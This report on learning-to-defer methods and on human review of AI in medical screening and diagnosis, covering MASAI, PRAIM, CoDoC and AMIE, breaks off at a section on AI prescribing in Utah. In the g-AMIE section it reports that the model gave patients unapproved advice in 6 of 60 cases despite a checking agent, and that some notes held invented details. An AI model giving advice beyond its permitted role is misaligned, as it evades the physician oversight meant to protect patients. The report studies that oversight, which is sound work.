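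In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) introduced the term "learning to defer" for systems that take the person's abilities into account. They gave the example of a model that is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment. A model that only avoids cases it handles badly would pass these to the doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should decide despite its uncertainty. It should also pass on more cases of a disease the doctor knows well. They proved that rejection with a fixed penalty is a special case of learning to defer, in which the person's expected loss is the same on every case. They also applied the argument to fairness, reasoning that if a decision-maker is biased against a group, a less biased model should defer less often on members of that group.

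*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) shows that, to make as few errors as possible, a system should defer when the expert is at least as likely to be right on that case as the model's best label. If each consultation also has a cost, the rule is again *p* > *h* + *c*/*L*, but *p* and *h* now vary from case to case.

One way to teach a model this rule is to add "defer" to its list of labels. Training rewards the model for putting probability on the right label, and also for putting probability on "defer" when the expert got the case right. Over many examples, the probability the model gives to "defer" comes to reflect how often the expert is right on that sort of case.

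A developer could instead train the model as usual, estimate the expert's accuracy separately and compare the two. Mozannar and Sontag show why this can go wrong when the model is too simple to fit all the cases. In their example, the cases fall into two groups, and the expert is always right on the larger one. The model can only separate the labels with a straight line. Trained alone, it fits one line to both groups and does badly on both. Training it together with the deferral rule lets it leave the larger group to the expert and fit the smaller one well. The advantage of joint training should shrink as models become more capable, though an expert may still have information that the model lacks.

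In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (2019), Raghu, Blumer and colleagues measured how much dividing cases between doctors and a model could reduce errors. They used retinal photographs that many doctors had graded independently and for which a group of doctors had then agreed on a grade. Measured against the agreed grades, the doctors' error rate was about 5.5% and the model's was 4%. Although the model was more accurate overall, the best division of the photographs between the doctors and the model reduced the error rate to about 3.5%.

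The model was better than the doctors on most photographs where the two differed, but the doctors were less likely to err on about 5% of them. Raghu and colleagues trained two small additional networks, one to predict where the model would be wrong and one to predict where doctors would disagree, and ranked photographs by the difference between the two predictions. This ranking beat both the doctors and the model. Ranking by the model's uncertainty alone also beat both, but by less. It identified 35% of the photographs on which the model made no errors, compared with 44% for the ranking that used both predictions. A ranking based on the true error rates did much better than either, so the main weakness was in predicting who would be wrong.

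Some of the gain in that study came from reallocating doctors' time. When the model took over some of the photographs, doctors could give more than one opinion on each of the rest. In the formula, a second opinion raises *c* and lowers *h*. It's worth having if *hL* falls by more than the extra opinion costs. If an error costs $20,000 and an opinion costs $40, *h* only has to fall by more than 0.2 percentage points.

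### The data that learning to defer needs

For each training case, Mozannar and Sontag's method needs the case, the true answer and the expert's decision. Few organisations have all three. A hospital where doctors review only flagged cases has no expert decisions on the rest, so it cannot tell whether they would have done better on some of the outputs it released. Madras and colleagues suggest pooling decisions from many people, arguing that people tend to make similar mistakes. This makes the data easier to collect but hides the differences between reviewers.

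Because real decisions were hard to obtain, Madras and colleagues tested their method on partly artificial data, and Mozannar and Sontag used simulated experts for chest X-rays. These tests show that the methods work if experts have predictable strengths, but are weak evidence about how predictable a particular doctor or underwriter is.

The usual methods for training a deferral rule with several experts require a decision from every expert on every case. In *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025) asked at most one expert per case, and only when the answer was likely to change the rule. They matched the accuracy of standard training with less than 40% of the expert queries. Their method still assumes that the true answers are already known, and finding the true answer for a medical image might require a biopsy or a panel of specialists.

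Deferral also has a limit that better data cannot remove. Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *To Ask or Not to Ask*, describe a task with four possible answers and two relevant facts. The model has one fact, for example from vital signs, and the doctor has the other, for example from the patient's account. Each fact rules out two of the four answers, so accuracy is 50% whether the model or the doctor decides, but someone with both facts would always be right. They propose asking the expert for information that a second model then combines with its own. A reviewer who can see the model's evidence could also combine the facts, so the example is mainly an argument against handing over a case without that evidence.

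### Limited reviewer time

The formula assumes that another review is always available for $40. In the first row of the table, all 1,000 cases are worth reviewing. If reviewers have time for only 300, they should take those where a review prevents the largest loss, which here are the cases in the three lowest confidence bands. One more review would then go to a case in the 80–90% band, where it would cut the chance of error from 15% to 3% and save $2,360 after paying the reviewer. Economists call this saving the shadow price of the reviewer's time. When it is so far above the $40 cost of a review, the organisation should hire more reviewers.

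*Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (Wu, Kher and Smyth, 2026) proves that when each person or model must handle a fixed share of cases, the best assignment gives each case to whoever has the highest expected accuracy after subtracting a set amount for each one's time. Even if the person is better than the model on every case, the person should get the cases where their advantage is largest, which may not be the hardest ones.

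To apply this to cases that arrive one at a time, Wu and colleagues keep a running tally for each person or model. When a person or model gets more than their share of cases, their tally goes up and they become less likely to get the next one. The tally controls each one's long-run share, but cases can still arrive in bunches and have to wait.

Suppose one reviewer can handle ten cases an hour on average. If cases arrive at random and review times vary randomly, the average time from arrival to decision is 1/(10 − arrivals per hour) hours, by a standard result in queueing theory.

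| Flagged cases per hour | Average time to a decision | Average number waiting or under review | Total delay caused by one more case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 30 minutes | 4 | 2.5 hours |
| 9 | 1 hour | 9 | 10 hours |
| 9.5 | 2 hours | 19 | 40 hours |

Going from 8 cases an hour to 9.5 adds less than a fifth to the workload but quadruples the average time a case spends waiting and under review. At ten or more cases an hour, the queue grows without limit. If every review took exactly six minutes, the delays would be shorter, but the average time would still rise from 18 minutes to just over an hour.

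The last column matters most for setting a threshold. At 9.5 cases an hour, another flagged case itself spends two hours in the queue and adds 38 hours to the waits of others. If an hour's delay costs $20 per case, the full cost of a review is $90 at 8 cases an hour ($40 for the reviewer and $50 for delay) and $840 at 9.5. For a $20,000 error and a reviewer who is wrong 3% of the time, the chance of error that justifies a review rises from about 3.5% at 8 cases an hour to 7.2% at 9.5. For a $500 error, it rises from 21% to more than 100%, so no such case is worth adding to the queue at the higher rate.

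### A threshold that moves with the backlog

In October 2026, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues worked out the best deferral rule for a system with such a queue, in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026). In each round, a language model answers a question and attaches a confidence level. The system either releases the answer or adds the question to the experts' queue. The cost of the round is

*c*hold × *B* + *c*exp × *A* + *c*e × (1 − *A*) × (1 − *Y*)

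where *B* is the number of questions in the queue, *A* is 1 if the system defers and 0 if it releases the answer, and *Y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Every question in the queue thus costs *c*hold per round, each deferral costs *c*exp, and each wrong answer that the system releases costs *c*e.

Under the best rule, the system defers an answer when the expected cost of an error is higher than the full cost of a deferral, which is *c*exp plus the expected increase in future costs from a longer queue. As the queue grows, the cost of a deferral rises, and the system releases answers that it would have deferred when the queue was shorter. When the queue is full, it has to release everything. If the experts always finish before the next question arrives, no queue forms and the rule is the same as Chow's.

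Saketos and colleagues simulated this with a model that was right 68% of the time, an error cost of 2, a review cost of 0.25 and a holding cost of 0.1. When the experts had a 20% chance of finishing a question in each round, the system released answers whose estimated accuracy was above a threshold that averaged 27%. When the experts always finished within one round, the threshold was 87.5%, and the share of questions answered correctly, by the model or an expert, rose from 77% to 99%.

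With a threshold of 27%, the system releases some answers that are more likely wrong than right. This is the cheapest choice only because the system must either release an answer or queue it for review. A clinic or law firm may be able to withhold the answer instead, if having no answer does less harm than having a wrong one.

### Labels only from reviewed cases

To apply the rule, the system needs to estimate how often answers at each confidence level are right. It can do this from the experts' decisions, but only for questions it defers, because it gets no feedback on the answers it releases.

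This can make an early error permanent in a system that relies on simple averages. Suppose answers at some level are right 60% of the time, and the first one an expert checks happens to be right. The estimated accuracy is then 100%, so the system releases every later answer at that level, gets no more labels and never corrects the estimate. In 100 runs on one set of mathematics questions, such a system deferred between 15% and 31% of the questions. Its extra cost compared with the best policy ranged from 11 to 10,658, in units where a wrong answer counts as 1. Runs with fewer deferrals tended to have higher costs.

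Saketos and colleagues avoid the trap by assuming the lowest model accuracy that is plausible given the labels so far. When there are few labels, this estimate is low, so the system defers more cases to the experts and collects more labels. As labels accumulate, the estimate approaches the true accuracy. The system accounts for the queue throughout, so it collects fewer labels when the experts are busy.

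A test of the method used MedMCQA, a collection of about 187,000 multiple-choice questions, mostly from medical entrance and professional exams. Two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B, answered each question 20 times, and the confidence score was the share of attempts that gave the most common answer. The score barely helped identify correct answers. Accuracy hardly changed with the score below full agreement, and even when all 20 attempts agreed, Qwen3-4B was right only 79% of the time and Qwen3-0.6B 68%.

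In the test, a review cost a quarter as much as an error, and the experts had a 35% chance of finishing a question in each round. The table shows the extra cost over 100,000 questions, compared with a policy that was given the true accuracy at each level from the start. An extra cost of 100 is the same as 100 more wrong answers.

| How the system decided | Extra cost, Qwen3-4B | Extra cost, Qwen3-0.6B |
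|---|---|---|
| Cautious estimates, adjusted for the queue | 100 | 106 |
| Less cautious estimates, adjusted for the queue | 40 | 75 |
| Simple averages, adjusted for the queue | 2,237 | 2,443 |
| Confidence score taken at face value, adjusted for the queue | 2,579 | 1,501 |
| Cautious estimates, ignoring the queue unless full | 7,611 | 21,835 |

Ignoring the queue for expert review hurt performance more than any other mistake, because the system kept the queue nearly full and was penalized for the delays. The effect depends on how busy the experts are. In a separate test where they finished every question immediately, methods that ignored the queue did as well as those that accounted for it.

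The score was much better on school mathematics questions. For Qwen3-0.6B, trusting the score as given had an extra cost of 146, compared with 288 for the cautious method and 94 for the less cautious one. Learning from reviews is therefore most valuable when nobody knows whether the score can be trusted, as in medicine. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites a similar finding by Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025) that escalating medical questions according to the model's confidence did not improve cost-efficiency.

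Saketos and colleagues assume that experts are always right, and in the tests the experts' answers came from the exam key. With real reviewers, the threshold would also have to allow for their error rate. Each reviewer mistake would let an error through and give the system a false label. The system also receives only the confidence level, not the question, so it cannot pick out the questions on which an expert has the largest advantage.

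A sample audit would provide the labels that this method lacks, including at confidence levels where the system has stopped deferring to reviewers. The audit takes reviewers' time, but the checks can usually wait until the queue is short.

### What review costs in breast screening

In British breast screening, two people read each mammogram, and some cases go to a further review called arbitration. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026), Warren, Venton and colleagues tested how replacing the second reader with AI affects the workload. They used records of 45,602 women from two London centres, software from Google, and 22 readers who arbitrated in pairs. The women had already received their care, so the experiment did not affect it.

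| | Centre 1, two people | Centre 1, person and AI | Centre 2, two people | Centre 2, person and AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readings by one person | 46,038 | 23,019 | 45,166 | 22,583 |
| Arbitrations | 891 | 2,158 | 2,558 | 3,125 |

Human readings fell by 50% at both centres, but arbitrations rose by 142% at Centre 1 and 22% at Centre 2. Centre 1 arbitrated only when the two readers disagreed, and the AI disagreed with the first reader more often than the second human reader had. Centre 2 arbitrated every case that either reader wanted to recall for more tests, so it already had many arbitrations.

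Warren and colleagues estimate that reading time fell by 36% at centre 1 and 44% at centre 2, assuming an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading. They did not time the arbitrations and took that ratio from a 2005 study of older detection software. Their percentages also appear to leave arbitration out of the original workload. If it is included, the savings are 33% and 34%. The software could not process the mammograms of another 8.7% of the women originally selected, for example because they had implants. Two people would still have to read those, which reduces the saving to roughly 31% at both centres.

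AI would still save time if the ratio were well above five. At centre 1, the AI removed 23,019 readings and added 1,267 arbitrations, so an arbitration would have to take as long as 18 readings to cancel the saving. At centre 2, it would have to take as long as 40. But different staff may do the two jobs, and if arbitrators are the staff a centre is shortest of, more than doubling their caseload could create a queue even while total reading time falls. Warren and colleagues did not do a full cost analysis.

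The final decisions were about as accurate with the AI as with two people. Specificity was 96.8% compared with 96.5%, and sensitivity was 49.2% compared with 48.0%. (Sensitivity is low because the study counts every cancer diagnosed within 39 months, including many that nobody could have been expected to see at the time of screening.)

Arbitration also removed most of the AI's potential benefit. Before arbitration, the first reader and the AI together had recalled 32% of the women whose cancer appeared between screening visits, about twice as many as two human readers had. After arbitration, they recalled 9%, compared with 6% for two human readers. Arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer and 2,307 who did not, avoiding about 25 false alarms for each cancer passed over. In many of the 93 cases, the AI had marked the wrong part of the breast, so following its advice might not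 have led to an earlier diagnosis.

Whether those arbitrations were worthwhile depends on how much worse a delayed diagnosis is than an unnecessary recall. A centre could reduce the number of arbitrations by raising the score at which the AI marks a mammogram as suspicious. This would save arbitrators' time and prevent some false alarms, but the AI would also miss more early cancers before any arbitrator could see them.

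## Medical diagnosis: dividing cases between system and clinician

In the British breast-screening study, the AI replaced one reader on every mammogram, regardless of how suspicious the image looked. A screening programme can instead use the AI's score to decide how much human attention each case gets.

Routing by risk directs the most attention to the cases most likely to show disease, while routing by uncertainty directs it to the cases the software is most likely to get wrong. A retinal photograph with a 97% probability of disease would go to a doctor under routing by risk, because the patient is probably ill. Routing by uncertainty would release the label "disease" without a doctor's review, because the software is probably right.

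### One radiologist or two: the MASAI trial

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether one radiologist is enough for most women. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading supported by Transpara, a commercial AI system (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*).

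Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The scale should put about a tenth of mammograms at each score, but only 7.2% of those in the trial scored 10. The software failed to score another 0.7%, which went to the usual two radiologists. In both groups, a radiologist could refer a difficult case to a consensus meeting of two radiologists.

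The score also affected how the radiologists read. They could see it from the start, and for scores of 8 or more they could turn on marks around suspicious areas after looking for themselves. Hernström and colleagues wanted the score to make readers slower to recall women with low scores and less likely to overlook cancer in women with high ones. Roughly the highest-scoring 1% of mammograms also carried a flag telling radiologists to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The radiologists recalled only 38.9% of these women, so they were clearly not just following the software.

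| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Consensus meetings | 2,023 | 1,958 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |

Readings fell by 44.2%. The totals roughly match a count that treats each consensus meeting as two readings. If a meeting takes as long as five readings, as Warren and colleagues assumed for arbitration in Britain, the reduction in workload is about 42%. Unlike at the first London centre, the number of meetings hardly rose, because the software's result did not count as a separate opinion that could create a disagreement.

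Finding more cancers does not prove that single reading is safe, because some cancers found at screening would never have harmed the woman. The AI group had more cancers that had not spread beyond where they began (68 compared with 45), and some of these may have been harmless. The trial's main outcome was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next visit is due.

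*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) tested for non-inferiority, which means that AI-supported reading is not worse than double reading by more than a set margin. This test suits a change that saves radiologists' time, since a programme can justify dropping the second reader if women are no worse off. It also suits a rare outcome such as interval cancer, because a trial would need roughly 1.2 million women to have an 80% chance of confirming a fall as small as the one in the table.

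The margin was 20%, so the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's rate to the other group's could not extend above 1.2. The ratio was 0.88, with an interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so AI-supported reading narrowly passed. The result is compatible with 35% fewer interval cancers and also with 18% more, which would be one extra cancer for about every 3,200 women screened. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* notes that the 12% fall was not statistically significant.

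Sensitivity rose significantly, from 73.8% (262 of 355 cancers) to 80.5% (338 of 420). Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those and the interval cancers. Most of the rise comes from the extra cancers found at screening, so any harmless ones among them make the AI look better.

MASAI also can't separate the effect of routing from the effect of the scores and marks that radiologists saw. Routing alone can only remove second readings, so radiologists probably found the extra cancers because of the marks and because they paid closer attention to high scores. In Norwegian data, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that the version of Transpara used in MASAI gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of screen-detected cancers, but to only 45.0% of interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, more than half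 of the women whose cancers two readers had missed would have had only one reader. A newer version gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers and to about the same share of interval cancers as before.

Many Swedish regions have started to use AI-supported screening, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

### A tag, a gap and a safety net: PRAIM

In the German study PRAIM, two radiologists read every mammogram, and the software influenced how they spent their time. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women aged 50 to 69 who were screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The software, made by the German company Vara, gives each mammogram a score between 0 and 1 and has two thresholds.

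Mammograms below the lower threshold, 56.7% of the total, get a "normal" tag. Radiologists see the tag in their list of cases and can open the tagged mammograms one after another for quick reading. Those above the upper threshold, about 1.5%, are covered by a "safety net". The radiologist reads the mammogram without help, and an alert appears only if they call it normal. The alert marks the suspicious area, and the radiologist must either change their decision or reject the alert. The remaining 42% or so are unclassified, with neither a tag nor an alert.

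Among the 260,739 women in the AI group, the safety net produced 2,233 alerts. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of them, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or one diagnosis for every 11 alerts. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, although the other radiologist, who read independently, might have caught some. The safety net is meant to catch errors where the software is confident and the radiologist is wrong, which reviewing only uncertain outputs would miss.

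The software also tagged 154,891 mammograms in the AI group as "normal". Radiologists nevertheless sent 8,032 of these to a consensus conference and recalled 1,905 women, of whom 20 had cancer. These 20 were confident errors by the software, about one in 7,700 tagged mammograms. There may have been other cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed.

Radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, or 17.6% more with AI (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was about the same, at 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without it. This evidence is weaker than MASAI's because the study did not assign women to the groups at random. Radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use the AI viewer, and a case counted in the AI group if either of its two radiologists used it.

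Some radiologists read the tagged mammograms in the AI viewer and then switched to their old software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer at first could not enlarge all four images together. The comparison group therefore had disproportionately many suspicious mammograms. The unadjusted rates were 6.4 and 6.0, so more than half of the reported difference comes from the statistical correction for this imbalance. Eisemann and colleagues had to change their analysis plan to make this correction, but they tested it in simulations and several alternative analyses. The randomised trial in Sweden also found a rise, which gives the result some support.

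About 0.6 of the extra cancers detected with AI per 1,000 women were an early form confined to the milk ducts, which may never become dangerous. The 2025 results do not include interval cancers, so they cannot show how much the extra detection helped the women.

Median reading times in the AI group were 16 seconds for tagged mammograms, 30 seconds for unclassified ones and 99 seconds for those in the safety net. Radiologists spent more time on mammograms that the software rated more suspicious. But nobody measured reading times without AI, so these times do not show how much the tag itself sped up reading. Tagged mammograms may be easier to read, or readers may look less carefully once they have seen the tag.

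Eisemann and colleagues also simulated a service in which nobody reads the tagged mammograms. Detection was still 16.7% higher than with two unaided radiologists, and recalls were 15.0% lower. In the AI group, this service would have missed the 20 cancers but spared 1,885 women a false alarm, or about 94 women for each missed cancer.

This would remove 56.7% of the readings but only an estimated 43% of the reading time, because the tagged mammograms took 39 seconds to read on average and the others took 67. At 39 seconds each, one radiologist spends about 84 hours reading tagged mammograms for every cancer found among them, and the total doubles when two radiologists read each one. A programme short of radiologists could probably find more cancers by using those hours elsewhere. However, the simulation assumes that radiologists would read the remaining mammograms as they did in the study,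 and it does not cover cancers that appeared later.

### Retinal photographs that no doctor reads

Park, Oh and colleagues in Seoul tested this stronger form of routing in *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases* (2026), using 6,904 retinal photographs that three specialists had already read. They simulated what would have happened if software had closed every case it labelled negative and a doctor had read only the rest. Diabetic eye screening in Scotland works in a similar way. The study's software comes from the Korean company VUNO, which employs some of the researchers.

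| Disease | Photographs a doctor still reads | Sensitivity if a doctor reads all | Sensitivity with triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetic retinopathy | 7–8% | 91.7% | 88.4% |
| Retinal vein occlusion (a blocked vein) | 12% | 98.1% | 98.1% |
| Age-related macular degeneration | 14–17% | 85.7% | 84.5% |
| Any of the three | 28–30% | 91.2% | 90.4% |

The workload cuts for the single diseases are about 92%, 88% and 85%. A clinic that looks for all three would get a smaller cut, because a photograph that is negative for one disease may be positive for another. The 70% to 72% cut in the last row is more realistic.

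For diabetic retinopathy, triage missed about three more of every 100 photographs showing disease. The increase for macular degeneration was smaller but also statistically significant. Doctors raised fewer false alarms under triage because they saw fewer healthy eyes, but these reductions were not statistically significant when the analysis allowed for differences between doctors.

Based on the earlier data used to set them, VUNO's thresholds should have caught 99% of diseased photographs. In these photographs, the software alone caught only 93.1% of diabetic retinopathy, according to *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* (Baek, Oh and colleagues, 2026), which used the same collection. Park and colleagues found that a stricter threshold cut the loss of sensitivity for this disease from about three percentage points to one, while doctors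 had to read only about one more photograph in every hundred. For macular degeneration, the stricter threshold raised the share that doctors read to between 18% and 22% but recovered little of the lost sensitivity.

The savings are probably somewhat overstated. Park and colleagues judged a specialist's reading by whether it matched the one the other two agreed on, and they left out photographs on which those two disagreed. For macular degeneration, this removed 6% to 12% of the photographs, likely including many of the hardest. With all photographs included, doctors would have had to read 19.6% of them for that disease.

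Baek and colleagues tested a more cautious arrangement, in which the software and one doctor both read every photograph and a second doctor decided if they disagreed. This took 1.02 to 1.11 human readings per photograph, compared with 2.00 to 2.10 when two doctors read first and a third settled disagreements. For diabetic retinopathy, sensitivity was 95.9% to 96.8%, depending on which doctors took part, compared with 97.4% for doctors alone. The difference was not statistically significant. The comparison somewhat favours the doctors, because the final labels started from their own readings.

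The doctors corrected the software's false alarms much more reliably than its misses. For diabetic retinopathy, they corrected 65 to 70 of 72 false alarms but only 17 to 20 of 37 misses. For macular degeneration, they corrected as few as 2 of 67 misses. The final decision is a majority vote, so the doctors can correct a miss only if both see the disease. Doctors also often miss disease in the same photographs as the software. Even so, a doctor who looks at every photograph can catch disease in some patients whom the triage system would have sent home.

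### CoDoC and the range in which to defer

MASAI and the Korean triage system send cases with high scores to clinicians. In 2023, researchers at Google proposed CoDoC, a system that can also accept a diagnosis of disease without a clinician. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023) explain in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* that CoDoC works with an existing diagnostic model and learns at which of that model's scores a clinician does better than the model.

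For each past case, CoDoC needs the model's score between 0 and 1, the clinician's opinion and the true answer, for example from a biopsy. It doesn't need the image. From a few hundred such cases, it estimates how the relative accuracy of model and clinician changes with the score.

Suppose the model was right on 199 of 200 past cases with scores below 0.1, and clinicians were right on 196. For scores between 0.1 and 0.2, the model was right on 180 of 200 and clinicians on 190. CoDoC would accept the model's answer below 0.1 and start deferring to clinicians above it. If the model became more accurate than clinicians again at 0.9, the range for deferral would run from 0.1 to 0.9. With other data it might run from 0.05 to 0.6. An ordinary confidence threshold always gives a range centred on 0.5, which is the wrong place if clinicians are much better at avoiding one kind of error than the other.

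This is a simple form of learning to defer, and like other forms, it needs clinicians' decisions on cases they would not normally see. It also treats all cases with the same score alike, even if a clinician would find one easy and another very hard.

In a test on British mammograms, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual reading process without missing more cancers. In simulations where the AI could act alone on some cases, clinicians read two thirds fewer cases. All the data were historical, and no clinic used the system. The main prospective results published since then come from other designs, such as MASAI and PRAIM. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes other studies, in which software adds a third reading and sends high-scoring mammograms to a consensus conference. In all of these designs, people still decide whether to recall a woman,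 so none of them tests CoDoC's option of letting the AI decide some cases alone.

### Risk or uncertainty

The four imaging systems treat low, middle and high scores as follows.

| System | Low score | Middle score | High score | What the score is used for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | One radiologist | One radiologist | Two radiologists | Routing by risk |
| PRAIM | Two radiologists and a "normal" tag | Two radiologists, no help | Two radiologists, with an alert if one calls it normal | The software advises only when confident |
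| Retinal triage | No doctor | One doctor if above the threshold | One doctor | Routing by risk |
| CoDoC | No clinician | Clinician | No clinician | Routing by uncertainty, adjusted for the clinician's accuracy |

In screening, routing by risk and routing by uncertainty can select nearly the same cases, because the riskiest cases are also the least certain as long as the probability of disease stays below 50%. Even if every cancer in MASAI's AI group, including the interval cancers, had been in a woman with a score of 10, only about 11% of the women with that score would have had cancer. "No cancer" would still be by far the more likely label for a typical mammogram scored 10, though with less confidence than for lower scores.

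Routing by risk and routing by uncertainty differ when disease is more likely than not, and when the score itself is unreliable. For example, two mammograms might both have an average estimated cancer risk of 3%, but the system's submodels all give about 3% for the first and range from 0 to 30% for the second. Routing by risk treats the two the same, while a check on disagreement among the submodels would send the second to a clinician.

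Park and colleagues suggest adding a check of this sort or having a doctor review borderline negatives. Some of the photographs that their triage system missed might be hard to catch with either method. They included one showing advanced diabetic disease and another showing scars from laser treatment. Both images were unusual rather than subtle, and the software may have classified them as negative with high confidence.

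In *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025) object to routing cases by confidence alone. They argue that some decisions matter so much that they need a person even when the AI is confident, and they criticise CoDoC for ignoring this. They would let software act alone when it is confident that a result is normal, but show a clinician the results it is confident are abnormal. Their example is bowel biopsies, of which 30% to 40% are normal.

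Weighing the two kinds of error by their consequences, as in the earlier retinopathy example, answers part of this objection. It favours accepting a confident "disease" label when a false alarm has minor consequences, such as an unnecessary follow-up visit. But a false alarm may also lead to an unnecessary operation, which can do lasting harm.

Jia and colleagues also point out that the score may leave out what a doctor knows about the patient. If two women have identical mammograms but one has had breast cancer before, software that analyzes only the images gives both the same score. The researchers propose that a hospital also consider the patient's history and the known weaknesses of its software and staff. This is sensible, but they have not shown in patients that the extra criteria give better results than a score alone.

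### AMIE: history from the AI, advice from a physician

A consultation is harder to route by score than a photograph, because the AI produces dozens of messages and any of them might contain bad advice. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues at Google (2025) divided the work by task instead. They adapted AMIE, a medical system built on Google's Gemini language models, to ask the questions but leave all diagnoses and treatment advice to a physician. They call this version guardrailed AMIE, or g-AMIE.

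The system asks about the patient's symptoms and history, forms a list of possible diagnoses and asks more questions to narrow it down. A second AI agent checks each message before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contain advice for that patient, making up to three attempts. At the end of the conversation, a third agent writes a medical note and a draft message giving the patient a diagnosis and next steps. A physician later reads both alongside the conversation, edits them, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

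This is sign-off review, so neither risk nor uncertainty decides which cases the physician sees. Confidence only helps determine when g-AMIE stops asking questions.

The researchers tested g-AMIE on 60 invented cases played by actors. For comparison, a group of primary care physicians with up to about five years' experience and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants took histories from the same actors under the same ban on giving advice. More experienced physicians then reviewed the results without knowing who had taken the history.

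| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations without individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| First-listed diagnosis right | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Draft message accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |

The human groups were at some disadvantage because clinicians do not normally consult by text under a ban on giving advice, and Vedadi and colleagues say that the study probably underestimates the clinicians' abilities. The check on g-AMIE's messages also did not reliably block advice. In 6 of the 60 cases, g-AMIE gave the actor advice that no physician had approved.

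Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less physician time than a full consultation by text in an earlier study. This is a large saving for a service in which a physician must approve everything, but much smaller than the savings in imaging, where some cases need no physician.

Independent physicians judged that the reviewers' edits improved the diagnoses in 4 of the 60 cases and made them worse in 13. Some edits had other purposes, such as shortening the notes or removing invented details. Reviewers also often added advice to seek more urgent care. This is worrying because the review happens later, so a patient who needs urgent care has to wait for that advice. A clinic would need a fixed rule that sends patients with certain symptoms to a person immediately. On average, g-AMIE asked about only 64% of the warning signs that the examiners considered important, though the two human groups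 asked about fewer.

A different version of AMIE has since been tried with real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues had 100 patients at a Boston clinic chat with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. This version did tell patients about possible diagnoses, which they could discuss with their clinician. A physician watched every chat live and could stop it if, for example, the patient was in distress or the conversation might lead to harm.

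Supervisors did not have to stop any of the 100 chats, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. They stepped in with remarks three times, once because AMIE had placed a past operation in the future. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that supervisors corrected or added to as many as six chats. The study appeared in *The Lancet* in October 2026 (Schaekermann, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*, 2026).

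For the 98 patients who also attended their appointment, AMIE's list included the diagnosis doctors had reached eight weeks later in 90% of cases. That diagnosis was among the first three in 75% of cases and at the top in 56%. Physicians who did not know the source rated AMIE's diagnoses and the safety of its treatment plans about as highly as those of the clinic's staff, but found the staff's plans more practical and better value for money. The clinic had excluded emergencies, pregnant patients and people with mental health complaints, so the safety result does not cover some of the patients for whom a mistake could be most serious.

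Because a physician was present for every chat, the study could not show whether later review is safe or saves time. It does show one way later review can fail. The clinic's staff received the transcript and a summary before the appointment, but in 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, they reported not having had a chance to read either.

In February 2026, Schaekermann and Chen announced a larger trial with the American healthcare provider Included Health, subject to ethical approval (*Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*). The trial would compare conversational AI with standard practice in online consultations across the United States.

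## Reducing review in stages: AI prescribing in Utah

In the tests of AMIE, a physician supervised or approved every case. A pilot in Utah began the same way, but its rules let physicians check fewer cases over time. Doctronic, a health technology company, runs an AI system there that renews prescriptions for people with long-term conditions.

Renewing a prescription normally requires a licensed practitioner. Under Utah's "regulatory sandbox", the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and a profession's regulator can temporarily suspend a rule for one company. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* contains Doctronic's terms. The parties signed it in October 2025, despite the word "Draft" in its title. Doctronic's renewal service opened in January 2026.

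### The agreement with Doctronic

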